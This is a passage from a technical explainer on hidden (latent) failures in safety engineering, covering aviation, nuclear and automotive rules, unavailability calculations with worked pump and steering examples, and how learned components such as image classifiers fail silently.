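Airbus suggested that the purpose of the mandatory inspections was to "detect" failures rather than to "prevent" them. The FAA kept "prevent", explaining that a crew that detects the latent failure prevents the catastrophic condition from developing. The pairing argument therefore applies to maintenance too, since an inspection that comes after the first failure can still keep it from combining with a second.

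Garmin also questioned whether the FAA had justified the cost of applying these limits to systems that had never had them. The FAA replied that manufacturers already had to meet nearly identical European requirements, in force since 2020, so the American rule would cost them little or nothing extra. That is a fair answer about the additional cost, but it doesn't address whether the limits were worth their cost when European regulators first imposed them.

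### Several hidden failures at once

A pair is enough to expose the rusted shaft, but hidden failures can accumulate. Suppose the plant fits a device that turns the standby pump's shaft every hour and sounds an alarm if it sticks. The device then breaks, without any sign that it has done so. An analyst who pairs the failures gets these results:

| Failures present | Result |
|---|---|
| Turning device broken, main pump stops | Standby pump takes over |
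| Turning device broken, standby shaft stuck | Water still flows, no alarm |
| Standby shaft stuck, main pump stops | Alarm had already prompted a repair of the shaft |
| All three | No water |

No pair of failures looks alarming, because in each pair the plant either keeps its cooling or has had a warning. But the three failures don't need to happen at the same time. If the device breaks in spring and the shaft sticks in summer, by autumn the plant is again one fault away from losing its cooling. Analysing failures in pairs misses this danger, just as analysing them singly did before the plant fitted the device.

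The four rules deal with this case differently.

| Rule | Covers several hidden failures? |
|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Partly: the second-failure instruction stops at two, but analysts must also identify dangerous "multiple failures" |
| IEEE 379 | Yes, for every non-detectable failure that analysts have identified |
| IMO | Not reliably: a device may need no monitoring if its failure alone leaves redundancy intact |
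| FAA | Partly: the two numerical limits cover latent-plus-one only, but the average-risk limit and the duty to minimise latency apply to larger combinations |

The military phrase about multiple failures is broad enough to cover the turning device, but the paragraph gives no method for finding such combinations and no number at which to stop. A careful analyst could find this one by using both instructions together. Because the turning device is a safety item, the analyst pairs its failure with the condition that requires it, a stuck shaft. Nobody would detect that combination, so the analyst adds a third failure, that of the main pump. A less careful analyst could follow the instruction to add a second failure and never reach the third.

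The gap in the IMO wording comes from defining redundancy as the ability to survive a single failure. If the turning device breaks, the plant can still survive the loss of its main pump, so on a literal reading the device needs no monitor. On that reading, two standby pumps would also need no monitors, because if either one fails unnoticed, the plant still has a working spare. But if both fail, the redundancy is gone. A designer can close the gap by monitoring every backup, whether or not the plant has others.

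The aviation rule has a similar boundary. After the Lauda accident, the FAA required a third lock in the thrust reverser system, so that it would take three failures instead of two for the reverser to deploy in flight. This was an improvement, but it also means the special limits on latent-plus-one no longer apply to that accident. If two of the three failures could stay hidden, an aircraft could again be flying one failure away from disaster, and the protection would depend on the overall average and on how well the manufacturer had minimised the latency.

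IEEE 379 is quick to apply, and the analyst doesn't have to decide how many failures to combine. With 20 hidden failures out of 400, the analyst assumes all 20 are present and works through the other 380 one at a time, which takes about 63 hours at ten minutes each. But the assumption may be far too harsh. If each of the 20 is rare and the crew could find it during an annual overhaul, the chance that all are present together is tiny, and designers could spend a great deal of money protecting against it. Having every hidden failure present also isn't always the worst case. A valve can't be stuck open and stuck shut at once, and one failure can sometimes cancel the effect of another, so the analyst may need to start from several different sets of hidden failures.

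The strict assumption makes sense where no test will ever find the failure, because such failures only accumulate. Where tests do find hidden failures, the numerical approach gives a better account of the risk, provided the probabilities are credible and the failures are independent. The FAA's guidance counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can prove them independent. If damp in the pump room could both rust the shaft and corrode the turning device, an analyst following that guidance would count the two as one failure and the main pump's breakdown as the second.

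## How much risk does it add that a failure stays hidden?

The longer a failure stays hidden, the more risk it adds. An analyst can work out the added risk from how often each item fails and how long a failure goes unnoticed.

### The average over a test interval

Suppose the standby pump fails at a constant rate λ (lambda), meaning that in each hour a working pump has the same small chance λ of failing. The crew tests it every T hours and repairs it straight away if it has failed. The probability that it has failed by t hours after a test is

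F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

This is close to λt as long as λt is well below 1. The probability therefore climbs in nearly a straight line, from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next. The main pump may break down at any point in the interval, so the analyst needs the average:

average unavailability = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT) ≈ λT/2

Unavailability is the probability that an item would not work if needed at a random moment. The result makes sense because a failure is as likely to occur early in the interval as late, so it stays hidden for half the interval on average. A repair that takes R hours adds λR to the unavailability. When an alarm reports the failure immediately, the unavailability is just λR.

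Multiplying the standby's unavailability by the main pump's failure rate gives the frequency of the dangerous pair, in which the standby has already failed when the main pump stops:

rate of the pair ≈ λ(standby) × T/2 × λ(main)

The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US nuclear regulator, uses the same approximations. It treats order-of-magnitude results as precise enough, since nobody knows the failure rates much more precisely than that.

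### The two pumps in numbers

Suppose the standby pump fails once in 100,000 hours on average and the main pump once in 10,000. If an alarm reports every standby failure and the crew repairs it in one hour, the standby is unavailable 0.001% of the time, and the main pump fails while the standby is down about 10⁻⁹ times an hour, or once in a billion hours. If only a test every 1,000 hours (about six weeks) reveals the failure, the standby is unavailable 0.5% of the time on average, and the double failure occurs about 5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour. That is 500 times as often, because a standby failure lasts 500 hours on average instead of one.

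| How the crew learns of a standby failure | Average unavailability of the standby | Pairs per hour | One pair in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, repair in one hour | 0.00001 | 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 years |
| Test every 1,000 hours | 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 228 years |
| No test in 10,000 hours | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 23 years |

Over the 10,000 hours without a test, the last row amounts to a 1 in 20 chance of losing all cooling. An exact calculation gives about 1 in 28. The approximation is higher mainly because, in it, a failed standby stays out of service even after the main pump's breakdown has exposed the failure.

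A full count would also include the opposite order, in which the main pump stops first and the standby fails during the repair. If that repair also takes an hour, this adds another 10⁻⁹ per hour, which doubles the figure in the first row and leaves the others almost unchanged. The ratio between the first two rows then falls from 500 to 250.

In an aircraft, an unavailability of 0.005 would be five times the FAA's 1 in 1,000 limit on latent failures. The crew could meet that limit by testing every 200 hours.

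When two failures are both hidden, the exposure time enters the calculation twice. The chance that both are present t hours after a test is about λ₁t × λ₂t, which averages λ₁λ₂T²/3 over a test interval of length T. Multiplying the two failures' average probabilities instead gives λ₁λ₂T²/4, which is a quarter too low. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015) warn against this shortcut in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*.

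MathPages' *Latent Catastrophe* analyzes an aircraft that can develop two hidden faults, which maintenance crews find and repair every 1,400 flight hours. Suppose engineers add an indicator that grounds the aircraft when both faults are present but gives no warning of either one alone. The average probability of having both at once falls by a factor of about 63, because the double fault can then last no longer than one 7.5-hour flight.

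### Checks that catch only some failures

Few alarms detect every kind of failure. A steering controller in *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) has three sensors, each of which can shut down or drift. A shutdown is always detected, but a drifting sensor still seems to work while its output is wrong. If two sensors drift, they outvote the good one.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of an item's dangerous failures that automatic checks detect. NTNU describes a version of the FMEA worksheet for estimating it, in which the analyst enters 1 for each failure mode that the checks can detect and 0 for each one they can't, together with its failure rate. The covered failures then have a short exposure time and the others a long one. With coverage c, the standby's unavailability becomes

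cλR + (1 − c)λT/2

The next table uses a one-hour repair for detected failures and a test every 1,000 hours for the rest.

| Coverage | Pairs per hour from detected failures | Pairs per hour from undetected failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 90% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 99% | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100% | 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 10⁻⁹ |

At 90 percent coverage, the checks miss a tenth of the failures, and those account for 98 percent of the risk. At 99 percent, the missed failures still account for more than four-fifths of the risk, and the pair of failures occurs six times as often as it would with a perfect alarm. Detected and undetected failures contribute equally to the risk only when coverage reaches about 99.8 percent.

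Under the formula, fitting a check with 90 percent coverage reduces the risk about as much as testing ten times as often, so the plant's managers can pick whichever is cheaper.

### Tests that miss something

Periodic tests can also miss failures. Running the standby pump for five minutes shows that it starts, but not that it could carry the full flow for two days.

Brissaud and Oliveira divide dangerous failures into those that automatic checks detect at once, those that a periodic test finds, and those that only a real emergency would reveal. One of their cases is a single safety device with 2.7 dangerous failures per million hours, a test every six months, and a period of eight years. Their figures give this breakdown:

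| Share of failures | How people find them | Share of unavailability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Automatic check, then about a day's repair | 0.4% |
| 45% | Six-monthly test | 36% |
| 5% | Only a real emergency | 63% |

The device is unavailable about 0.75 percent of the time. An analyst who assumed that the six-monthly test finds every failure would get about 0.3 percent and understate the risk by a factor of two and a half. Brissaud and Oliveira calculated the same case with fault trees and three other methods, and the results agreed to within 1 percent, so the assumption about the test matters far more here than the choice of method.

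Testing can also do harm. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list failures caused by the test, defects that it introduces, and crews who test the wrong component. Even a faultless test may take the standby pump out of service. If each test does so for two hours, the pump's unavailability is about λT/2 + 2/T, which is lowest when the crew tests roughly every 630 hours. Testing every 100 hours would make the pump unavailable 2 percent of the time, about three times as often as it would be with tests every 1,000 hours.

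### When the detector has failed

Operators in the control room can't tell a broken alarm from a healthy pump, because both are silent. Suppose the standby's alarm has 99 percent coverage, but it fails once in 100,000 hours and nobody tests it for 10,000 hours. It will be broken for about 5 percent of that time, which lowers the effective coverage to about 94 percent. If the pump is still tested every 1,000 hours, the pair of failures occurs about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, five times the figure in the coverage table.

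Failed detectors matter much less in some car electronics. Nabarun Das and Bill Taylor analyse electric power steering in *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO 26262* (In Compliance Magazine, 2016). The circuit that powers the steering motor can deliver too much current, making the car steer without a command. Das and Taylor put the rate of this failure at 28 FIT (failures in time), or 28 failures per billion hours. A check on the motor current catches 90 percent of these failures and opens a relay to cut the power.

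The remaining 10 percent, or 2.8 FIT, are dangerous immediately. The other 25.2 FIT are dangerous only if the check has already failed. The car tests the relay at every start, about once an hour, so a relay fault that this test can find stays hidden for an hour at most. One that it can't find may last for the life of the car. Das and Taylor combine these cases as

P(hazard) = P(E) × (1 − X) + P(E) × X × [P(SM, T) × (1 − Y) + P(SM, t) × Y]

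P(E) is the probability that the motor circuit fails, and X is the check's coverage. P(SM, T) is the probability that the check fails during the car's life, and P(SM, t) is the probability that it fails between two start-up tests. Y is the coverage of the start-up test.

In their full calculation, only 0.02 percent of the hazard came from pairs of faults. This differs from the result for the pumps because a steering fault that the check misses is dangerous on its own. The parts are also very reliable, and a car spends few hours in use. Das and Taylor assume a working life of 9,500 hours in another example.

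The start-up test could also fail. Atsushi Sakurai (*In Compliance Magazine*, 2017) sets the failure rate of such second-level checks to zero because harm would then require three faults, and ISO 26262 (the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles) classes such faults as safe. This reasoning leaves out faults that accumulate slowly, as with the pump's turning device. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) points out that the standard does require analysts to consider combinations of more than two faults when a safety concept relies on redundant safety mechanisms, but that most analyses stop at two.

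Sakurai includes a case that simpler formulas omit, in which the main function fails before its backup does and nobody notices. For example, if a backup circuit keeps the headlights on after their microcomputer stops, the driver may not know that the car is relying on the backup.

### The two ISO 26262 metrics

ISO 26262 assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that the level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises, and how well a driver could control it. At ASIL D, the target for the overall rate of dangerous random hardware failures is 10 FIT (failures per billion hours).

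The standard also has two metrics for how well a design deals with faults. They use these classes:

- A single-point fault causes the hazard by itself, and no safety mechanism covers it.
- A residual fault also causes the hazard by itself, because the safety mechanism for that part misses it.
- A multiple-point fault causes the hazard only together with another, independent fault. It is latent if no safety mechanism detects it and the driver doesn't perceive it within a set time.
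- A safe fault doesn't significantly increase the chance of the hazard.

With λ for the failure rate of each safety-related part, and subscripts for the classes, the metrics are:

single-point fault metric = 1 − Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF) / Σλ

latent-fault metric = 1 − Σλ_MPF,latent / Σ(λ − λ_SPF − λ_RF)

The ASIL D targets are at least 99 percent for the single-point metric and at least 90 percent for the latent metric. The single-point metric treats every multiple-point fault as harmless. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* calls this somewhat unusual and suggests it is probably why the standard also needs the latent metric.

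Suppose the hardware of the steering circuit's current check fails at 100 FIT, and the start-up test detects 90 percent of those failures.

| Part | Total (FIT) | Residual (FIT) | Latent (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor circuit | 28 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Current check | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | 128 | 2.8 | 10 |

The single-point fault metric is 1 − 2.8/128, or 97.8 percent, and the latent-fault metric is 1 − 10/125.2, or 92.0 percent. The design meets the latent-fault target but misses the single-point target, even though its dangerous failure rate of about 2.8 FIT is well below the limit of 10 FIT. To meet the single-point target, the design would need a current check that catches at least 95.4 percent of the motor circuit's failures.

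Without the start-up test, all 100 FIT of the check's faults become latent, and the latent-fault metric drops to 20 percent. Over a life of 9,500 hours, the overall dangerous failure rate rises by only about 0.01 FIT. If the failure rates are right, the start-up test is barely worth having, so the latent-fault target makes more sense as protection against errors in those rates.

Both metrics are ratios, so they can improve without the product becoming safer. *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, by Grosse, Hampton and colleagues, calculates them for a memory buffer with error correction. Enlarging the buffer from 16 entries to 1,024 raised the single-point metric from 90.6 to 97.2 percent and the latent metric from 76.6 to 87.5 percent, because most of the added circuitry was protected memory. But the number of possible faults in the unprotected control logic also rose, from 658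 to 17,466.

The first estimate for the small buffer was deliberately cautious, at 85.4 percent. Grosse and colleagues raised it to 90.6 percent without changing the circuit, by showing that about half the faults in the decoder could do no harm and that existing checks caught some of the rest.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

The calculations depend on four assumptions, any of which may be false for a real product.

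- **The test restores the item to new.** The exposure time goes back to zero only if the test finds every fault and the repair introduces none. For any fault that the test misses, the exposure time keeps growing, as it did for the 5 percent in Brissaud and Oliveira's case.
- **The analyst knows the coverage.** Coverage is often an estimate, and it may change with age. *Active Learning For Repairable Hardware Systems With Partial Coverage* (2025) therefore defines it as a function of time. If wear triples the rate of the failures that a check misses and leaves the others alone, 90 percent coverage falls to 75.
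- **The failures are independent.** Suppose 1 percent of the standby's failures come from a cause that also stops the main pump. That alone disables both pumps 10⁻⁷ times an hour, a hundred times the figure for a perfect alarm but only a fifth of the figure for a test every 1,000 hours. Shared causes therefore matter most in designs that have already dealt with hidden failures. When Brissaud and Oliveira added a second, identical device, unavailability fell by a factor of 17, where full independence would have given more than 100.
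- **The failure rate is constant.** A shaft that rusts gradually is more likely to stick in its fifth year than in its first. An undersized impeller has no failure rate in this sense, since it is as wrong in the first hour as in the thousandth, and frequent tests help only if one of them can reveal it. Schildbach makes a similar point about software, which doesn't fail randomly as hardware does, and the two ISO metrics cover only random hardware faults. It is therefore unclear what number, if any, an analyst should use as λ for a learned component.

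## How do learned components fail without anyone noticing?

A learned component can give wrong answers for months while its diagnostics show nothing unusual. These silent faults have at least five causes, and ordinary diagnostics miss each for a different reason.

### A confident answer to an unusual input

The forklift's classifier fails this way when it labels a crouching worker "clear". Nothing ensures that its labels are correct in scenes unlike its training photographs. Its confidence score comes from the same calculation as the label, so the score can be high even when the label is wrong.

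In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. While a pedestrian was within 30 metres, the detector had to report them with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. In 100 ordinary runs it was 99 percent reliable. They made another 100 runs difficult with rain, fog, glare and street furniture that partly hid the pedestrian. The detector failed to meet the requirement in 31 of these, each time without any sign of trouble. In one run, glare from a low sun filled the image for about a second and a half, and the detector missed a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. In two others, it confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue.

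A brief drop in confidence also counted as a failure, so not all 31 failures were missed pedestrians. The researchers also designed the hard runs to expose weaknesses, so 31 percent is not a failure rate for ordinary roads.

Software diagnostics typically check that a program is running and that its output arrives on time and in a permitted format. An incorrect output of "statue" passes all these checks. To catch the mistake, a device would have to correctly identify what is in front of the car, which is the detector's own task.

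### Slow loss of accuracy

Suppose the warehouse gradually replaces its orange safety vests with dark green ones and fits dimmer lamps. The network stays the same, but more of the camera images now fall outside what the training photographs covered, and the classifier misses more workers each month. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) say in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* that such shifts between training and operational data often trigger errors in learned components.

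No single output reveals that a learned component's performance has declined. To detect the decline, someone has to label a fresh sample of images by hand and compare the error rate with last year's, and even then they may be measuring the wrong thing. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86 and 88 percent over five checks while the variety of its outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5.

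A component that runs on a supplier's computers can also change without its users' knowledge. In March 2023, developers using OpenAI's language model GPT-4 found that it had started following instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. According to Bajaj, posts on developer forums exposed the change after about a week, and no monitoring system raised an alarm.

### A sensor that still delivers plausible images

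Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, applied failure mode and effects analysis to a car's front camera. Each failure either stops the image or alters it. Altered images are the greater concern because a missing image is easy to detect. Ceccarelli and Secci simulated 130 variants of these failures and ran six object detectors on the results.

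The table shows how one detector, FastBox, performed. Average precision is a score from 0 to 100 percent that reflects both how many of the cars the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct.

| Condition of the camera | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Clean | 87% |
| Dirt on the lens | 86% on average, 78% at worst |
| Scratched or broken lens | 83% on average, 68% at worst |
| Raindrops on the lens | 71% on average, 38% at worst |
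| Flare from the sun | 60% |
| Uncorrected colour fringes, mild | 23% |
| Uncorrected colour fringes, strong | 7% |

The fringes appear because a lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts. Software inside the camera normally removes them, and a fault in that software harmed the detectors far more than dirt did. How bad an image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work on it. At one level of blur, none of the six detectors scored above 60 percent, although a person could still make out the cars. These detectors are several years old and their developers had not trained them on altered colours, so newer ones may cope better.

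A sensor can also be in perfect condition but point the wrong way. *FlowCalib* (2026) compares a misaligned lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) with a camera misaligned by the opposite angle. The angle between the two sensors was the same in both cases, but detection got much worse only when the lidar was misaligned. An automatic check that compares the sensors could find the mismatch but not identify which one had moved.

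Combining sensors may make a failure harder to notice. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that systems which give less weight to a degraded sensor keep working well but don't by themselves identify which sensor is faulty. A failure was hidden in the same way when the plant ran both pumps through one flow meter, because the healthy pump made up for the faulty one.

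### A new version that is worse on a rare case

Developers usually judge a retrained component by its average score. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies negative flips, cases that an old language model got right and its successor gets wrong. In one example, a teacher has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. An older version of Qwen gave the correct weekly total, $7,425. The newer version gave $2,925, which is what the teacher would earn from one weekday and a Saturday.

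Sheng and Lu analysed five model updates using programming tasks from one benchmark. The old versions solved between 43 and 125 of the tasks, and each new version failed on 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. The models were fairly small, and the researchers took only one answer from each, so the figures may not apply to larger systems.

Average accuracy doesn't show how many new errors an update introduces. Suppose the forklift's old classifier is right on 9,700 of 10,000 test images and the new one on 9,800. The update may have fixed 100 errors and introduced none, or fixed 300 and introduced 200. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives a similar example, in which two updates have the same net effect on accuracy but one introduces errors in 1 case in 10 and the other in 3 in 10. If only five of the test images show crouching workers, the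 new classifier could miss all five and lose just 0.05 percentage points of accuracy.

According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), an update to an image classifier can make it misclassify even images that the old version classified correctly and with high confidence.

### A number that changes without a crash

A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored in binary. In a common 32-bit format, a hardware fault that flips one bit of 0.5 might produce 0.50000006, −0.5 or about 1.7 × 10³⁸, depending on the bit. The first error is harmless, and the last will probably cause obvious trouble. The change to −0.5 is harder to notice because −0.5 is an ordinary value for a weight.

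Silent data corruption occurs when a processor produces a wrong result without any indication from the hardware. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that it caused 1.4 percent of the unexpected processor interruptions while Meta was training Llama 3. That figure includes only corruption that interrupted the work, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by the developers of Google's Gemini that corruption could affect its training every week or two.

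The largest errors are not always the most harmful. *TrainSDC* explains that some fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave permanent damage. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found both short spikes in the training error and lasting changes to the weights. They add that corruption may look like harmless numerical noise. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) warns that small errors from a permanent processor defect can build up over billions of updates.

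Error-correcting memory can catch a bit that flips in storage, but it can't catch a wrong result from a faulty arithmetic unit, because that result is stored as a valid number. Any damage this causes during training remains in the finished network. A checksum, a short code that shows whether a file has changed, won't reveal the damage if the developers first compute it after training, because the file was already damaged by then.

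A programming mistake can have the same result even when the hardware works correctly. Bajaj describes an error in a widely used training library that corrupted the updates while the usual training curves looked normal. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification.

### How many known failures were silent?

Bajaj also collected 36 failures of deployed systems from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press. In 19 of them (53 percent), no alert fired, and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

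| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 |
| Integration with the surrounding software | 10 | 4 |
| Faulty evaluation of the system | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0 |
| Drift in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |

These numbers are good evidence that silent failures happen, but weak evidence of how common they are, because all the cases became public and most were severe. The dataset can't include failures that nobody discovered, which makes silent failures look rarer than they are. Failures that set off an alarm and were quickly fixed are unlikely to reach a court, which makes silent failures look more common than they are.

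The labels have problems too. Bajaj defines faulty evaluation as silent, and without those five cases the silent share drops to 14 of 31, or 45 percent. Bajaj alone assigned the labels. A second engineer checked 20 incidents and agreed on all of them, but the agreement covered only the type of failure, not whether it was silent. "Silent" is supposed to mean that discovery took weeks or months, yet most safety and compliance failures have that label, and the median time to discovery in that group was 72 hours. One of the 36 cases, the British Post Office's Horizon system, was ordinary accounting software with no learned component.

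### Which part is the hidden failure?

A learned component can have a standing weakness, which is a class of inputs that it handles wrongly from the day it is deployed. For example, a forklift's classifier might never have been able to recognise crouching workers. This differs from a valve wearing out, because the valve worked before it failed and an analyst can estimate how often such failures happen.

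Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the weakness is constant because a trained image detector is a fixed mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same input. If the forklift's classifier labels a particular image "clear" today, it would have done so on the day of delivery and will do so tomorrow.

An analyst who wants to pair a hidden failure with a second fault can therefore treat either the wrong label or the weakness behind it as the hidden failure. The wrong label is closer to the everyday meaning of "failure", because the classifier doesn't do its job when it produces that label, whereas the weakness is strictly a fault.

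The weakness is nevertheless the right choice for the hidden failure because, like the rusted shaft, it has no visible effect and stays in place until something else goes wrong. The wrong label may last for only a few frames. An analyst who treated the label as the hidden failure would look for a second fault within the same second, find that the two almost never coincide, and conclude that the risk was tiny.

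The second fault is then the arrival of the triggering input, here a worker crouching in the truck's path. Nothing breaks when this happens. Possenti and colleagues note that the car industry's standards deal with equipment faults in ISO 26262 and with things like fog, called "triggering conditions", in ISO 21448. But in the paired analysis the crouching worker has the same role as the main pump's breakdown, because each turns a harmless-looking condition into an accident. If a laser scanner would also stop the truck, the scanner must fail too for the accident to happen.

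Unlike the weakness, the triggering input has a rate. If two warehouses use the same classifier, one where workers crouch behind pallets twice a day has a much higher risk than one where they do so twice a year. The rate therefore depends on the site as well as the classifier. The exposure time is the whole period in service, unless someone finds the weakness first.

Not every silent fault is a standing weakness from the first day. Some begin on a particular date, as hardware failures do.

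| Silent fault | What is already present | When it began | Second event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to an unusual input | Gap in the training data | Before deployment | A worker crouches |
| Loss of accuracy over time | Gap in the training data | Before deployment, but the site now meets it more often | A worker in a green vest appears |
| Fouled or misaligned sensor | Dirt or a bent bracket | A particular day in service | A scene in which the lost detail matters |
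| Worse performance after retraining | New gap | The day of the update | The rare case |
| Corruption during training | Damaged weights | Before deployment | An input that depends on those weights |
| Corruption in operation | Faulty processor | A particular day in service | A scene in which the wrong result matters |

The fouled sensor and the faulty processor can have ordinary failure rates, and the standby pump calculations apply to them with little change. The gaps in the training data and the damaged weights are harder cases.

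No learned component is right on every input, so on this view all of them have failed before they go into service. Knowing this helps an analyst only if they can name the weakness. They can enter "misses crouching workers" in a worksheet and pair it with the event that triggers it, but they can't do this with a weakness nobody has thought of. This limit is more serious for an image classifier than for a pump, which can fail in only a few ways.

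### Can a learned component have a failure rate?

Researchers disagree about whether to put a learned component's mistakes into a fault tree with a probability, as they would for a pump.

In an early paper, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argued that faults in machine learning can only raise a component's error rate. Such faults lead to one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input, and most software failures take that form too. Salay and colleagues therefore concluded that the standard's existing advice on failure analysis applied in principle to machine learning as well as other software.

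Salay and colleagues were much less confident about the error rate. An estimated rate is only a statistical guarantee, and the rate in service may differ. The training examples take the place of a specification but are necessarily incomplete, and they often include few of the most dangerous situations. For the most safety-critical uses, they thought it unlikely that better training data alone could bring the rate low enough, so they recommended further protection, such as a second recogniser built from different data.

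#### The case against rates

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, rejects applying hardware techniques such as FMEA and fault trees to learned components. Engineers developed these techniques for parts that break at random and have measured failure rates and repair times. Software failures are systematic, so only a change to the design or a similar factor can remove them. Khlaaf argues that measuring such failures as if they were random is technically infeasible and does nothing to uncover the flaw that causes them.

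Khlaaf also objects that studying parts one at a time misses harm that arises from the system as a whole. The alternative would be a system-level risk assessment based on a precise description of the conditions in which the product is meant to work. Khlaaf finds that general-purpose models usually lack such a description.

#### The case for rates

Pai agrees that a trained network's mistakes are systematic but argues that they can still have a probability, because the inputs arrive at random. The probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which the network is wrong:

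P(failure) = Σ P(x), over every input x with a wrong output

If the classifier is wrong only about crouching workers, and they appear in 1 scene in 10,000, its failure probability is 1 in 10,000.

Pai applies this to a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the area ahead, and a neural network looks for the sign in each image. Failure to give a warning counts as minor because the pilots are also watching for signs. The learned component's limit, derived from the system's fault tree, is 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

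The component examines 12 images and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses it in any one image with probability m, and the images are independent, then

P(no warning) = Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

With m = 0.1, this is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit, which the component reaches when m is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss the sign in no more than a tenth of images, which is surprisingly lenient.

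To work out how many test images this takes, Pai uses a general statistical bound:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the acceptable error in the measured miss rate, and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger error. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. The test then needs at least 26,393 independent images.

The model also assumes that the camera is clean, working and properly aligned, that nothing else in view looks like the sign, and that the mix of scenes doesn't change over time. These assumptions rule out several of the silent faults described above.

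#### Where the calculation breaks down

Independence is the weakest assumption. The 12 images show the same sign moments apart, so if the network misses it in one, it will probably miss it in the next. Pai acknowledges this and uses the formula only to set the requirements. Testers must then check the component against those requirements with realistic sequences of images.

That check is essential. Suppose 1 sign in 100 has faded paint that the network never recognises, and the network misses the other signs in 9.1 percent of images. The overall miss rate is 10 percent, as required, but the pilots get no warning for at least 1 sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit. Taking more pictures of a faded sign doesn't help, because the network misses it in all of them.

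The example supports part of each position. Pai is right that the component has a failure probability at a given airport, and designers need such a number to decide how good a detector must be. Khlaaf is also right that the number doesn't reveal the cause. A 10 percent miss rate could come from scattered misses or from misses on one kind of sign, and engineers can fix the second problem only if they know about it. But Khlaaf's objection is too broad in covering the fault tree's structure as well as its numbers, because an analyst can draw the combination of faded paint and an inattentive pilot without knowing how likely either is.

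Arshadizadeh and colleagues put the learned component's errors into a probabilistic model of the whole system and update the model in operation when the inputs start to differ from the training data. The updates account for error rates that change over time, but someone still has to supply the initial rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that estimating a reliable component's failure probability takes a lot of data, and it asks analysts to state how uncertain the estimate is.

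### No misses in 3,000 scenes

The forklift's developers can make such an estimate even if the classifier passes every test. Suppose they photograph workers in 3,000 independent scenes and the classifier finds all of them. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

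(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 1/1,000

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. With 95 percent confidence, the miss rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Yang and Wang used a slightly stricter version for the false alarms of their safety monitor. They saw none in 100 ordinary runs, which puts the upper limit at 3.6 percent, compared with 3 percent under the rule of three.

A limit of 1 in 1,000 still allows nearly one miss every five days if the truck encounters 200 workers a day. To support a limit of 1 in a million, the developers would need three million scenes without a miss. A single miss in the original 3,000 scenes would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

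The scenes must also be independent. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but if they all show the same worker in the same aisle, they count as little more than one scene.

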